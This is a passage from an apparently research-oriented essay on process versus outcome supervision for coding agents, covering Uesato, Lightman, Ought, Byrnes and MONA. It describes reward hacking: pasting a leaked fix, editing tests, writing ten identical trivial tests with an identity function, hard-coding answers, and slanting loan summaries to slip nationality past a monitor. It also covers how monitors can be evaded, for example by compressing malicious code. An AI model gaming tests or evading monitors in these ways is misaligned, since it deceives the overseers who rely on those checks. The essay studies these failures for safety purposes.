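But these are the steps a computer takes when it runs the program. The model's steps include opening a file, running a test and editing a function. Stuhlmüller and Byun's programming example explains why people trust a program, but a well-built program gives much less reason to trust whoever wrote it. Training changes the model that wrote the program, so the model's steps are the ones that matter for process supervision.

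The steps in a program and the steps a model takes to produce it are nearly the same when the model writes the whole program in one go, without tools, as in the experiment by Robeyns and Aitchison. Apart from any reasoning it writes first, the model's only work is producing the lines, so a comment on the third line is a comment on one of its steps. The case for calling this process supervision is strongest there, and it weakens as agents spend more of their effort on reading, searching and testing, none of which appears in the diff.

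### The case for outcome: two routes to one diff

Suppose two agents submit the same corrected version of `save_report`. One makes the file unwritable, notices that no error appears, removes the handler and runs the tests. The other finds a copy of the project's later fix that someone had left accessible, and pastes it in. A reviewer who sees only the diff has to give both the same verdict.

More careful reviewing doesn't help. If *d*(τ) is the diff that a trajectory τ produces, and the reward depends only on the diff, then the reward has the form

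*R*(τ) = *g*(*d*(τ)).

Two trajectories with the same diff get the same reward for any *g*, whether it is a test suite, a rubric with fifty criteria or a panel of maintainers. Under GRPO, both would get the same advantage, and if it were positive, training would make both the copying and the honest debugging more probable. A design reward might even favour the copy over an honest but clumsy solution, because the project's own fix has probably already been through review.

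Reviewers can sometimes guess from a diff how the agent produced it. A leftover debugging file suggests how the agent searched for the bug, and a special case for the exact value used in a test suggests that the agent was just trying to pass the test. But an agent that tidies up before submitting removes most of these clues.

Rewarding good diffs will also change how an agent works, since it has to work differently to produce better ones. That isn't enough to make the reward process supervision, because rewarding passed tests has the same effect and nobody calls that process supervision.

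### Equal answers and unequal reasoning

The closest parallel to code that passes its tests but is poorly designed comes from a DeepMind experiment. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, starting from a language model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, the model generated many solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. For process supervision, it trained on step-by-step solutions written by people.

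The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. Human annotators then looked at the correct answers and checked whether any step in the reasoning was wrong. The researchers also tried adding a reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, to choose among 96 attempts at each problem:

| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
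| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome, with reward model choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process, with reward model choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on outcomes gave the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". Checking the final answer can't catch this error, just as checking the printed text can't catch the mixed `LOG_WARNING()` code.

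The size of the gap in reasoning quality is less certain than it appears in the table, because the annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators found gives an error rate of 7.9% for outcome training and 4.8% for process training without the reward model. Counting errors that either one found gives 31.7% and 18.0%. Outcome training looks worse on both counts.

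The parallel with code fails in one important respect, because in one case outcome labels were enough to teach a model something close to process supervision. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on final answers, but it agreed with human labels for individual steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%), so it had apparently learned to check the reasoning. Using this model instead of the final answer as the reward in reinforcement learning cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

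The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Design is at the other extreme, because following a behaviour-preserving comment never changes a test result. Training a reward model on test results would therefore probably teach it little about design.

### What counts as a bad step

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a larger advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used harder competition problems and far more human labels, with about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions. They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions, then checked whether the chosen one had the right final answer. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

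The step-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step is therefore enough to give the whole solution a low score. If nine steps get 0.99 and one gets 0.4, the solution scores about 0.37.

This reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, which the models couldn't have seen in training, it scored 72.9%. The reward model trained on final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical sets, with a large reward model in place of the human labellers. Process supervision did better there too. The researchers think the earlier study found similar accuracy for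 the two methods because it used relatively few step labels.

These results provide little evidence about whether design comments would make code more likely to pass its tests. Lightman and colleagues judged success entirely by final answers, so process supervision helped in their experiment by locating the errors that led to wrong answers. A comment that asks for a behaviour-preserving change doesn't locate an error of that kind.

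Design also fits the labels awkwardly. Labellers of the maths data marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and neutral could mean a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. Many things that code reviewers object to fit that description. The researchers treated neutral steps as ambiguous and could count them as good or bad when scoring a solution. In design review, neutral would be the main category, and reviewers often disagree about it.

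Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues showed theirs the correct final answer, so both groups could tell whether the result was right. Judging a step "apart from the final result" therefore means giving a bad step a bad mark even if the result is good, which a judge can do while knowing the result.

### Does feedback have to come step by step?

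Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question whether step-level feedback is necessary at all. They compare learning from two datasets of past attempts. In one, each of the *H* steps in an attempt has its own reward, *r*₁ to *r*_*H*. In the other, each attempt has only the total,

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_*H*.

They prove that learning from totals increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in *H*, provided that the steps a good attempt would take appear often enough in the past attempts. Experts had feared an exponential factor.

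The learner can work out the step rewards without anyone scoring individual steps, by finding values whose sums fit the totals. Suppose attempts with careful reading and careful editing total 1.0, those with careful reading and hasty editing total 0.7, and those with hasty reading and careful editing total 0.6. Then careful editing is worth 0.3 more than hasty editing, and careful reading is worth 0.4 more than hasty reading.

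Later work limits this result. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate that having only totals multiplies the number of attempts needed by an extra factor of *H*, the number of steps, so a 50-step task could need about 50 times as many. They also consider tasks in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does. The outcome is then the product of the step rewards, each 0 or 1, and almost every failed attempt looks the same. In the worst case, the number of attempts needed grows as 2^*H*. With 20 steps, their bound implies that getting within one-eighth of the best possible success rate can take at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144, attempts.

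*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar exponential gap for some tasks where the agent gathers its own data, even when the task has only two steps. Coding probably falls between the easy and hard cases, because one broken step can make the whole test suite fail, but an agent can often go back and repair it.

For design comments, the more important limit is the original theorem's assumption that the total includes everything of value in the steps. Tests don't provide such a total. Suppose each step contributes *t* towards passing the tests and *q* towards good design. Test results give some information about the sum of the *t*'s but none about the *q*'s, so no amount of test data will recover the *q*'s. A reviewer's score for the finished diff would supply the sum of the *q*'s, and the theorem suggests that a learner could then work out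 which steps helped.

A design comment adds information about a quality that the tests don't measure. That information would be useful even as a single score at the end, so the comment's value doesn't depend on its being process supervision. If the quality doesn't show in the diff either, as with the copied fix, someone has to look at the trajectory.

Feedback on individual steps can still be outcome supervision. Jia and colleagues analyse a common way of scoring steps from results alone, in which developers run a model many times from a given point in a solution and record how often it succeeds. A step that raises the success rate from 40% to 60% scores +0.2. Developers could score every command a coding agent runs this way, but the scores would still be based on the tests, so a command that found a leaked fix would score very well.

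### Feedback on how an agent worked

The Qwen team's behaviour monitor, described in *The Verification Horizon*, is a clear example of process supervision for a coding agent. During reinforcement learning, it logs each rollout's commands, network access, file reads and edits, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. The patterns cover ways of passing the tests without doing the debugging the task was meant to require. A match brings a penalty, so a rollout can lose reward even if its final diff passes every test.

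The list changes during training, because a better model may find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. An AI reviewer regularly reads a sample of rollouts, concentrating on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and new shortcuts that recur go on the list.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the averages, with the bottom row added up from the other two:

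| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model solved far more problems without a flagged shortcut, though it looks worse if judged by tests alone because its pass rate was almost eight points lower. More than two-fifths of the unmonitored model's passes had been flagged, and on SWE-bench Verified the share was over half.

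The team also examined which shortcuts were associated with success, using a model that passed the tests in 59.99% of its training attempts. Most kinds of flagged behaviour were associated with lower pass rates. Retrieving an existing solution was a notable exception. It appeared in 4.32% of attempts, and those attempts had a pass rate of 72.34%. An outcome reward would tend to reinforce this behaviour, and so would a design reward if the retrieved code was tidy.

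The monitor's figures have the same weakness as many of the code-quality results, because the tool that penalized the model also measured its improvement. An attempt counts as clean if it triggers no pattern on the list, so a model that had learned a shortcut outside the list would also look clean. Updating the list makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Still, a clean pass also has to satisfy the tests, so avoiding the monitor can't alone explain the 20-point rise.

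Process supervision can also reward good steps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called P2T, which uses a project's human-written fix to select steps for an agent to imitate. The fix shows the finished code but not how someone could have discovered it. P2T therefore has language models turn the fix into a graph of facts and milestones, with links showing which ones must come before others. For `save_report`, the graph might require the agent to find that errors disappear, trace this to the handler, plan a change, and edit the code, in that order.

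At each step, some items on the graph are available because the agent has already established everything they depend on. The step's basic score is

(newly established items) / (available items),

and it drops to zero if the agent establishes any item that wasn't yet available. If two items are available and the agent establishes one, the step scores 0.5. If the agent goes straight to the correct edit without finding the cause, the step scores 0. A reviewer who saw only the diff would have no reason to object to that edit.

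P2T builds each trajectory from short segments, keeping the shortest candidate that makes enough progress, and trains on a finished trajectory only if its patch passes the tests. Compared with ordinary training on passing trajectories, training on about 1,800 selected tasks raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved by up to 10.8 points and cut the cost of each attempt by about 15%. The ordinary method also trains on some bad work. Between 7.6% and 9.3% of its passing trajectories, depending on the model that produced them, had used all 100 allowed turns without finishing normally and passed more or less by accident.

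### Five comments, classified

Whether a comment counts as process supervision depends on what it is about, whether it refers to a particular step in the agent's work, and whether the reviewer has to know what happens when the program runs. These five could all appear on one pull request. (A class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it, and a commit is a saved set of changes with a description.)

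| Comment | What it is about | Tied to a step in the agent's work? | Needs the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rename this" | How the program is built | No, to a name in the finished diff | No |
| "Split this class" | How the program is built | No, to a part of the finished diff | No |
| "This hides errors" | What the program does in an untested situation | No, to a line in the finished diff | No, though a test could confirm it |
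| "Separate these commits" | How the agent packaged its work | Loosely, to groups of edits | No |
| "Do not edit the test to pass" | How the agent worked | Yes, to the edit of the test | Partly, since the reviewer has to know that the test was failing |

The first three comments meet half of the definition of process supervision. The reviewer can make them without running the program, and they still apply even if every test passes. But they don't judge anything the agent did while writing the code.

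The comment "Separate these commits" is less like process supervision than it looks. Programmers often rearrange their commits before submitting them, so a tidy series may not show the order in which they worked. An agent could work chaotically, sort the result into neat commits at the end and still satisfy the reviewer.

Only the comment "Do not edit the test to pass" is clearly about the agent's conduct. In this case the diff shows the edit, because the test file is among the changed files, but the reviewer still has to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a test that was wrong to begin with. If the agent had changed the test temporarily and then restored it, only the trajectory would show the edit.

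Training can also reduce any precision a comment had, because GRPO and Span-KTO both apply a complaint about one line to everything the agent did.

A design comment could become process supervision if the reviewer made it before the code was written. Suppose an agent has to submit a plan before it edits anything, and the reviewer replies that a planned class does two jobs and should be two classes. This is the same advice as "split this class" in an ordinary pull request review, but it judges the plan, an intermediate step, instead of the finished code.

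## Do the safety arguments for supervising process apply to code review?

The safety arguments for supervising process apply only in part to code review. Reviewers who object to a design are usually predicting that it will cause trouble later, and the best-developed safety argument requires that kind of judgement. But the argument also depends on how training uses the judgement, and most of the methods developers use to train coding agents don't meet that requirement.

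### Ought's argument for judging steps

Ought's argument starts from the difficulty of measuring what people want. Nobody knows how to turn "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them" into a number, so developers train on a substitute that usually rises when things go well, such as profit or the share of tests passed. The substitute can't fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. A weak system mostly raises it by doing the job, but a much more capable system may find it easier to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution, and training will reinforce such behavior too.

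The remedy is to break the work into parts that people understand and to train each part on how well it performs its role. Someone who knows the role can judge the part without waiting for the final result. If training never uses the final result, a system gains nothing by faking it. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* made a similar claim for step-by-step labels, which directly train a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

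Judging steps also helps when results arrive too late to train on, and this part of the argument applies well to code review. Ought's examples are policy and forecasts that run for decades, but software design has the same problem on a smaller scale. A badly placed module boundary may cause no trouble until someone adds a feature two years later. The maintainer who insisted on chained `LOG_WARNING()` calls was judging in advance, when the judgement could still be of use.

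The claim about gaming applies less well to code review. Without an outcome measure, a system has no reason to fake outcomes, but it can game the judge's score instead.

Ought also admits that training everything end to end would almost always do better on any single metric. Suppose a company trains one model to plan changes and another to write them, rewarding each for its reviewers' approval. It then trains both on the share of pull requests merged, and that share rises by three points. The plans may then no longer describe the work, because the planning model is now rewarded for what its plans lead the other model to do.

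One commenter on Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* asks why anyone running such a system would resist that pressure, and thinks modular systems could win only if their parts are easy to reuse. Another doubts that processes stay easy to understand as they grow, and old software gives this doubt some support. This commenter argues that thousands of lines of human-written code can fail less predictably than a model trained for a known result, and would rather use limited human attention to specify the result.

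Ought's 2022 argument included the premise that AI systems weren't yet good at gaming metrics, but now they are. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI, reports a test in which it occurred 80% of the time. The rate was still 70% when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the designer probably intended.

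### Byrnes and the hidden work behind each step

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first thought the proposal was close to a shell game. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes (2023) imagines an AI that has to design cheaper laser sensors for cars. The AI repeatedly thinks, prints a proposed step and carries it out. Someone who reads the printouts sees a process, but each printout is also the outcome of thinking that nobody saw, and that thinking could be about anything that leads to a good printout. The same is true of a coding agent that submits six tidy pull requests in a row.

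After a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, Byrnes concluded that one version of the idea does achieve something, though its benefit has little to do with making the AI's reasoning visible. In this version, the AI may think for five hours in ways that no one can follow, but it can't affect the outside world while it is thinking. People check a sample of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and the resulting training update applies only to what the AI did since its previous step.

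This prevents one kind of accident, in which an AI does something slightly improper, does better at its task as a result, and nobody notices. Ordinary training then reinforces the behaviour, which becomes bolder over many rounds. That cycle can't start if no training signal ever passes back through a period in which actions had real consequences. Byrnes accepts this, and also accepts Karnofsky's view that an AI trained to make its proposals look better than they are is much less dangerous than one trained to seize resources.

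Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about how much process supervision leaves unsolved. A model can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes believes that long private thinking trains the skills that would make such a goal dangerous, including planning and anticipating the auditor. Karnofsky thinks goal misgeneralisation is noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewarding unintended results.

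Byrnes's stronger objection is that process supervision could make an AI less capable, because someone who judges a single step often lacks the context to judge it well. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That might be an excellent question, but the auditor would have to pick it out from thousands of similar proposals that aren't useful. Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge, because the auditor can't tell whether the AI really lacks the information. Byrnes thinks the loss of ability could be so large that a future AI trained this way would achieve nothing significant. He bases this on a particular picture of how such an AI would work, and says that process supervision might not reduce the ability of today's systems and might even improve it.

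Maintainers are better placed than Byrnes's auditor because they know the codebase, sometimes better than the agent does. But they don't know what the agent learned during an hour of debugging. For example, an agent that has traced a crash to one version of a library may propose an odd-looking restriction on that version. A maintainer who hasn't seen the crash may reasonably prefer a tidier change that doesn't fix the crash.

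### MONA: immediate reward plus foresight

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) turns the idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also wrote a post about the paper. Byrnes asked in the comments whether MONA was the idea he had described, and Rohin Shah replied that it was.

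Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at step *i*, the action that maximises the expected return

*r*ᵢ + E[ γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … ],

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for the current step, E means the average over what may happen next, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the agent to maximise

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Here *s*ᵢ is the situation and *a*ᵢ the action. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both terms belong to the current step, so later consequences count only as far as the overseer has foreseen them. The team cuts each recorded rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval if the reward doesn't already contain it, and then trains as usual.

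Byrnes describes an agent trained this way as writing each email as if the world would end when it pressed Send, with only its boss left to judge whether sending the email would have been a good idea. The agent still has a reason to impress its boss, but it has no reason to use one email to set up the next.

MONA is meant to stop *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the model needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward.

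### A worked example with two pull requests

Suppose an agent will open two pull requests on a reporting tool. The first saves reports to disk, and the second lets users upload them to a server. The agent can write the first change plainly or route everything through a convoluted new storage layer. These scores are invented:

| First change | Approval when submitted | Reward for the later upload change | Sum |
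|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Convoluted | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

With γ = 1, ordinary training favours the convoluted change, 1.6 to 1.4. MONA compares only the approvals for the first pull request, 0.9 for the plain change and 0.6 for the convoluted one, so it favours the plain change. Ordinary training still favours the convoluted change whenever γ is above 0.6, because 0.6 + γ is then larger than 0.9 + 0.5γ.

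Which choice is better depends on why the storage layer led to a higher reward. The layer may have made the upload change easier to write well, or it may catch every error and report success, so that the upload change passes its tests even when the server is down. The numbers could be the same in both cases, and ordinary training rewards the layer in both. MONA rewards it only if the reviewer can see beforehand how it will help. If the agent convinces the reviewer that uploads are coming next month, the approval might rise from 0.6 to 0.95, and MONA would then favor the layer too.

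Now suppose the reviewer waits until the upload change has gone through smoothly, then scores the convoluted first change 1.0 because it evidently worked. Training still gives each change only its own score, but the later result has now influenced the first change's score. Because 1.0 is more than 0.9, per-step approval now selects the convoluted change too, and would do so even if the layer were hiding errors.

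### Ten copies of one easy test

Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment has the same structure, with two steps. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates whether each test is valid and correct, but ignores how much of the problem the tests cover. In the second, the agent writes the code and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that pass, minus a small penalty for length. The rating of the tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

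The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each training method ten times from different random starting points. It told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because, without that instruction, the model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, strong reward hacking appeared after about 500 training steps. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, checking that `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` comes back as `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. Its solution was:

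```python
def test_function(A):
    return A
```

The MONA agent simply used `sorted(A)`. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. They earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on good tests that the team had held back. (The paper shows these scores as curves and doesn't state final values.)

An easy test is still valid and correct, so ten copies of it get as good a rating as ten varied tests. If varied tests lead to code that passes 80% of them, and ten copies lead to code that passes all of them, the total rewards before the length penalty are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. Ordinary training therefore reinforces writing the copies. MONA gives both sets of tests 0.1, so its training favors neither, and the agent presumably went on writing varied tests because it already tended to.

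Both methods used the same rewards, including the separate rating for the tests, so it was stopping the reward for the code from flowing back to the tests that prevented the hack, not feedback on each step. Shah describes giving feedback on process and passing rewards backwards in time as independent choices. Even if maintainers score every edit an agent makes, ordinary training could still teach the agent to use early edits to set up later rewards.

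Farquhar and colleagues built the experiment to make hacking easy to find and see, so it doesn't indicate how often coding agents would do this in real repositories. A judge that rated coverage would also have stopped this trick. The missing coverage rating represents whatever a reviewer fails to notice, which could be a lot on a large project.

### What happens when approval depends on results

The experiment closest to the case of the reviewer who waits uses loan applications. The model first summarises an application, and a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality through the summary's tone,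 writing more negatively about an English applicant than a Welsh one with identical finances. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. MONA agents did not do this, and they scored about as well as is possible from cash flow alone.

The team then changed how it calculated approval. It gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the result as approval instead of rating the summary. Each step still got only its own reward, but the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would decide by nationality, and the hacking returned.

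Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank kinds of approval from safest to least safe. In the safest kind, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task in their own way. A less restrictive kind is a prediction of the action's value, made without seeing what follows. Next, overseers can ask a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, whose judgement they may not fully understand. The last two kinds are based on simulated results and then on real results, and using real results amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

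An ordinary design comment predicts how valuable the code will be, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that this will often be the right kind of feedback. A score based on how many bugs the code caused over six months in use is at the opposite extreme, since it depends on observed outcomes. Test results for the pull request under review are also observed outcomes, but they are a milder case. In the discussion of the post, Shah recommends that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate consequence of each action, to avoid silly mistakes. If the pull request counts as one step, its test results are an immediate consequence, and a reviewer can look at them without making multi-step hacking possible again.

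### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit within one step. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a long chain of `if` statements that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Only the length penalty made this a poor strategy. Yao and colleagues' models also used a single-step hack when they wrote empty programs to avoid static-analysis findings. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful, provided that developers keep each step small enough to evaluate. A pull request that changes forty files may be too large to evaluate as one step.

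Performance may suffer as well. An agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In theory, the loss has a limit. If the approval for an action is the return an expert could expect after it, an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In code review, the agent's work would be at least as good as the reviewer's own if the reviewer could predict consequences perfectly, but no reviewer can.

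The agent also isn't guaranteed to avoid multi-step hacks. It might find one by chance in which every step looks good, or it might have goals that didn't come from the rewards. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems, because the damage they can do is limited and better monitoring should come first. It presents the method as preparation for AI far more capable than people.

Follow-up work has been modest. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the paper's toy experiment, in which an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the DeepMind team's released data, ordinary training ended with this hack in 91.5% of cases. MONA with perfect approval never did, and its agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect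 approval with a learned model, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that MONA is safe or that it reduces performance. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and the agent rarely finished its task, so it had few chances to cheat. The learned model had also seen examples of the hack during training, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise one.

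Other researchers combine step rewards differently. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes PURE, which values a sequence of steps by its lowest step reward instead of the sum, so that a few high scores can't make up for a bad step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that the usual summing is a primary cause of reward hacking when a model scores the steps, and that PURE's change substantially reduces it.

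This rule would still pick the convoluted pull request, whose worst score is 0.6, over the plain one, whose worst score is 0.5. It stops an agent from hiding a bad step behind good ones, but later results still affect the credit for earlier steps.

### Three conditions for a safety benefit

The example and the experiments suggest that training on review comments would bring MONA's benefit under three conditions.

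- **The reviewer judges before later results are known.** Otherwise the score can carry those results back into training, as it did when the reviewer waited and when a frozen model's loan decision served as approval.
- **The reviewer understands why the change helps.** A reviewer who approves the storage layer because a forecasting model rates it highly, or because the agent's odd choices have worked before, is passing on someone else's judgement. The layer could then earn approval for a reason the reviewer would reject.
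- **Training credits the judgement only to the step the reviewer judged.** The agent that wrote ten copies of a test had a rating for every step, and hacked anyway because the later reward also reached the earlier step.

None of these safety arguments depends on whether the comment is about design. "This will be hard to extend" and "this will lose data when the disk is full" are both predictions, and either could serve as approval. It also doesn't matter much whether a finished diff counts as process or outcome, as long as the reviewer judges it before its consequences appear. Design comments do have an advantage in timing, because they are nearly always about consequences that haven't happened yet.

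The training methods already described meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Method | Judged before later results? | Does the judge understand why the change helps? | Credited only to the step judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating revised code, or preferring it to the draft | Usually | Depends on the reviewer | Yes, if one pull request is one step |
| Span-KTO, from an engineer's next message | Not reliably, since engineers may have used the code | Often, as the request was theirs | Yes, to one response |
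| GRPO with tests and a quality score | The quality score can be; the tests run at the end | Depends on who wrote the criteria and who applies them | No, every action in the rollout shares the result |
| Qwen's behaviour monitor | Yes, for patterns already on the list | Yes, for those patterns | No, the whole rollout loses reward |
| Comments on a plan before coding | Yes | More likely, if the plan is short and honest | Only if later results don't change the plan's reward |

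#### Judging before results

Ordinary review meets the timing condition without being designed to, because reviewers have to decide whether to merge code before they know how well it will work over time. Model developers can undo this when they prepare the data. If they keep only comments on code that later proved reliable, or drop changes that a project eventually reversed, what the model learns depends on those later results.

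Rubrics that researchers select for agreement with test results, like those in *Before the Rollout Ends*, have the same problem. The post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah specifically rules out approval derived from outcomes. The step scores that Jia and colleagues analyse are an even clearer case, because they record how often a model succeeds from a given point. They closely resemble the loan experiment's frozen model.

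Much current research is moving away from judging steps independently of outcomes. According to *My FAULT* (2026), agent training now scores steps using learned models, further rollouts or hindsight. The paper's own method diagnoses errors in finished attempts and fits the weight of each kind of error to the outcomes. This may well train better agents, but it makes the influence of each judgement depend on outcomes.

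A related practice rewards good process only when the result is right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation that rewards reasoning only if the code runs successfully. Masud and colleagues similarly advise rewarding style only in working code. These rules are compatible with MONA's argument if a whole rollout counts as one step. But if each of an agent's commands is a step, credit for an early command depends on the final test result, so the timing condition fails.

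#### Understanding the change

The name of a training method doesn't show whether anyone understood the changes it rewarded. A maintainer who writes "split this class, because billing and email will change separately" evidently has a reason, while one who clicks "approve" on a long diff may not. Static analysers don't understand the code, but people can read and check their rules. The paper allows hand-written rules as a source of approval, though such rules are vulnerable to single-step hacking.

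LLM judges make the condition harder to check. If the judge favors a design for a benefit that no maintainer can see, it acts as the more powerful predictor in the paper's ordering, and the maintainer has to trust it. Asking the agent to explain its change can give a reviewer missing context, which partly answers Byrnes's objection about aeroplane bolts. The paper warns that such explanations can also make single-step hacking more likely, because the agent gains by being persuasive.

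#### Crediting one step

Most coding agents train on one issue at a time, and each rollout ends with the final diff, so no reward from a later pull request can reinforce choices made in an earlier one. This makes the training myopic across pull requests, though nobody designed it that way for safety. It would no longer be myopic in this sense if developers trained agents on a long series of pull requests and added up the rewards.

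The usual methods aren't myopic within a rollout, since GRPO gives every action in it the same advantage. An agent that writes its own tests and is rewarded for passing them is in the same position as the agent in DeepMind's experiment, unless hidden tests also check the code. Adding a design score to the total reward doesn't change this.

Penalties from a monitor can also teach an agent to evade the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for the bacteria it fails to kill. An agent whose malicious code triggers a scanner could learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The Qwen team keeps updating its list of forbidden shortcuts, which reduces this danger, but its agents still train on the results of whole rollouts.

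Reviewing plans is the most promising arrangement. A maintainer reads the agent's plan and scores how well it is likely to work, and training applies that score only to the plan. The agent then writes the code and gets a separate reward for it. If the developers later add the code's test results to the plan's reward, perhaps because this raises the pass rate, they are training the plan on ordinary return, which brings back the pressure that Ought predicted.

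The conditions also rule out rewarding the first version of a program for how well later stages go, which may be the most natural way to teach durable design. A developer might want to do this because agents on SlopCodeBench wrote programs that got harder to extend at each stage. But it passes reward backwards across steps, and an agent could earn that reward with a clean structure or with a first version that makes later failures harder to detect. The alternative is to base the reward on maintainers' predictions, made at the first stage, of how well the program will stand up to extension, and to use the later stages only to measure how good those predictions are. An agent trained that way would have less reason to plant something in the first version for its own later benefit, but it also wouldn't learn any design whose advantages the maintainers failed to foresee.

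## Does rewarding code that reviewers approve make faults easier or harder to find?

Rewarding code that reviewers approve could make faults easier or harder to find. Reviewers tend to approve of clear structure, and mistakes should be easier to spot in a clearly structured program. But a model can also earn the reward by making a faulty program look right without fixing the fault. The main experiments used maths solutions, short programs and web pages, not design comments. They suggest that rewarding approval alone makes faults harder to find, and that training for clarity helps if the reward also depends on a good check of correctness.

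Rewarding code that reviewers approve can make faults both easier and harder to find. Suppose 20 of every 100 patches contain a bug, and 16 of those 20 look untidy. Reviewers read untidy patches closely and catch 90% of their bugs, but they skim tidy ones and catch only 30%. On average, they find 14.4 + 1.2 = 15.6 of the 20 bugs. Training then makes every patch tidy without removing any bugs. If reviewers keep skimming tidy code, they will find only 6. If they realise that tidiness no longer helps predict bugs and read every patch closely, they will find 18, and the clearer structure may make the reading quicker.

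These numbers are invented, but untidiness is probably a useful clue today, because Kadam found that models that are worse at programming also leave more maintainability issues in their code.

### Is clearer code easier to work on?

Bandi and colleagues' older experiment with two systems suggests that better structure helps people change code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in code written with AI. Their study, *Echoes of AI*, had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of about the same quality.

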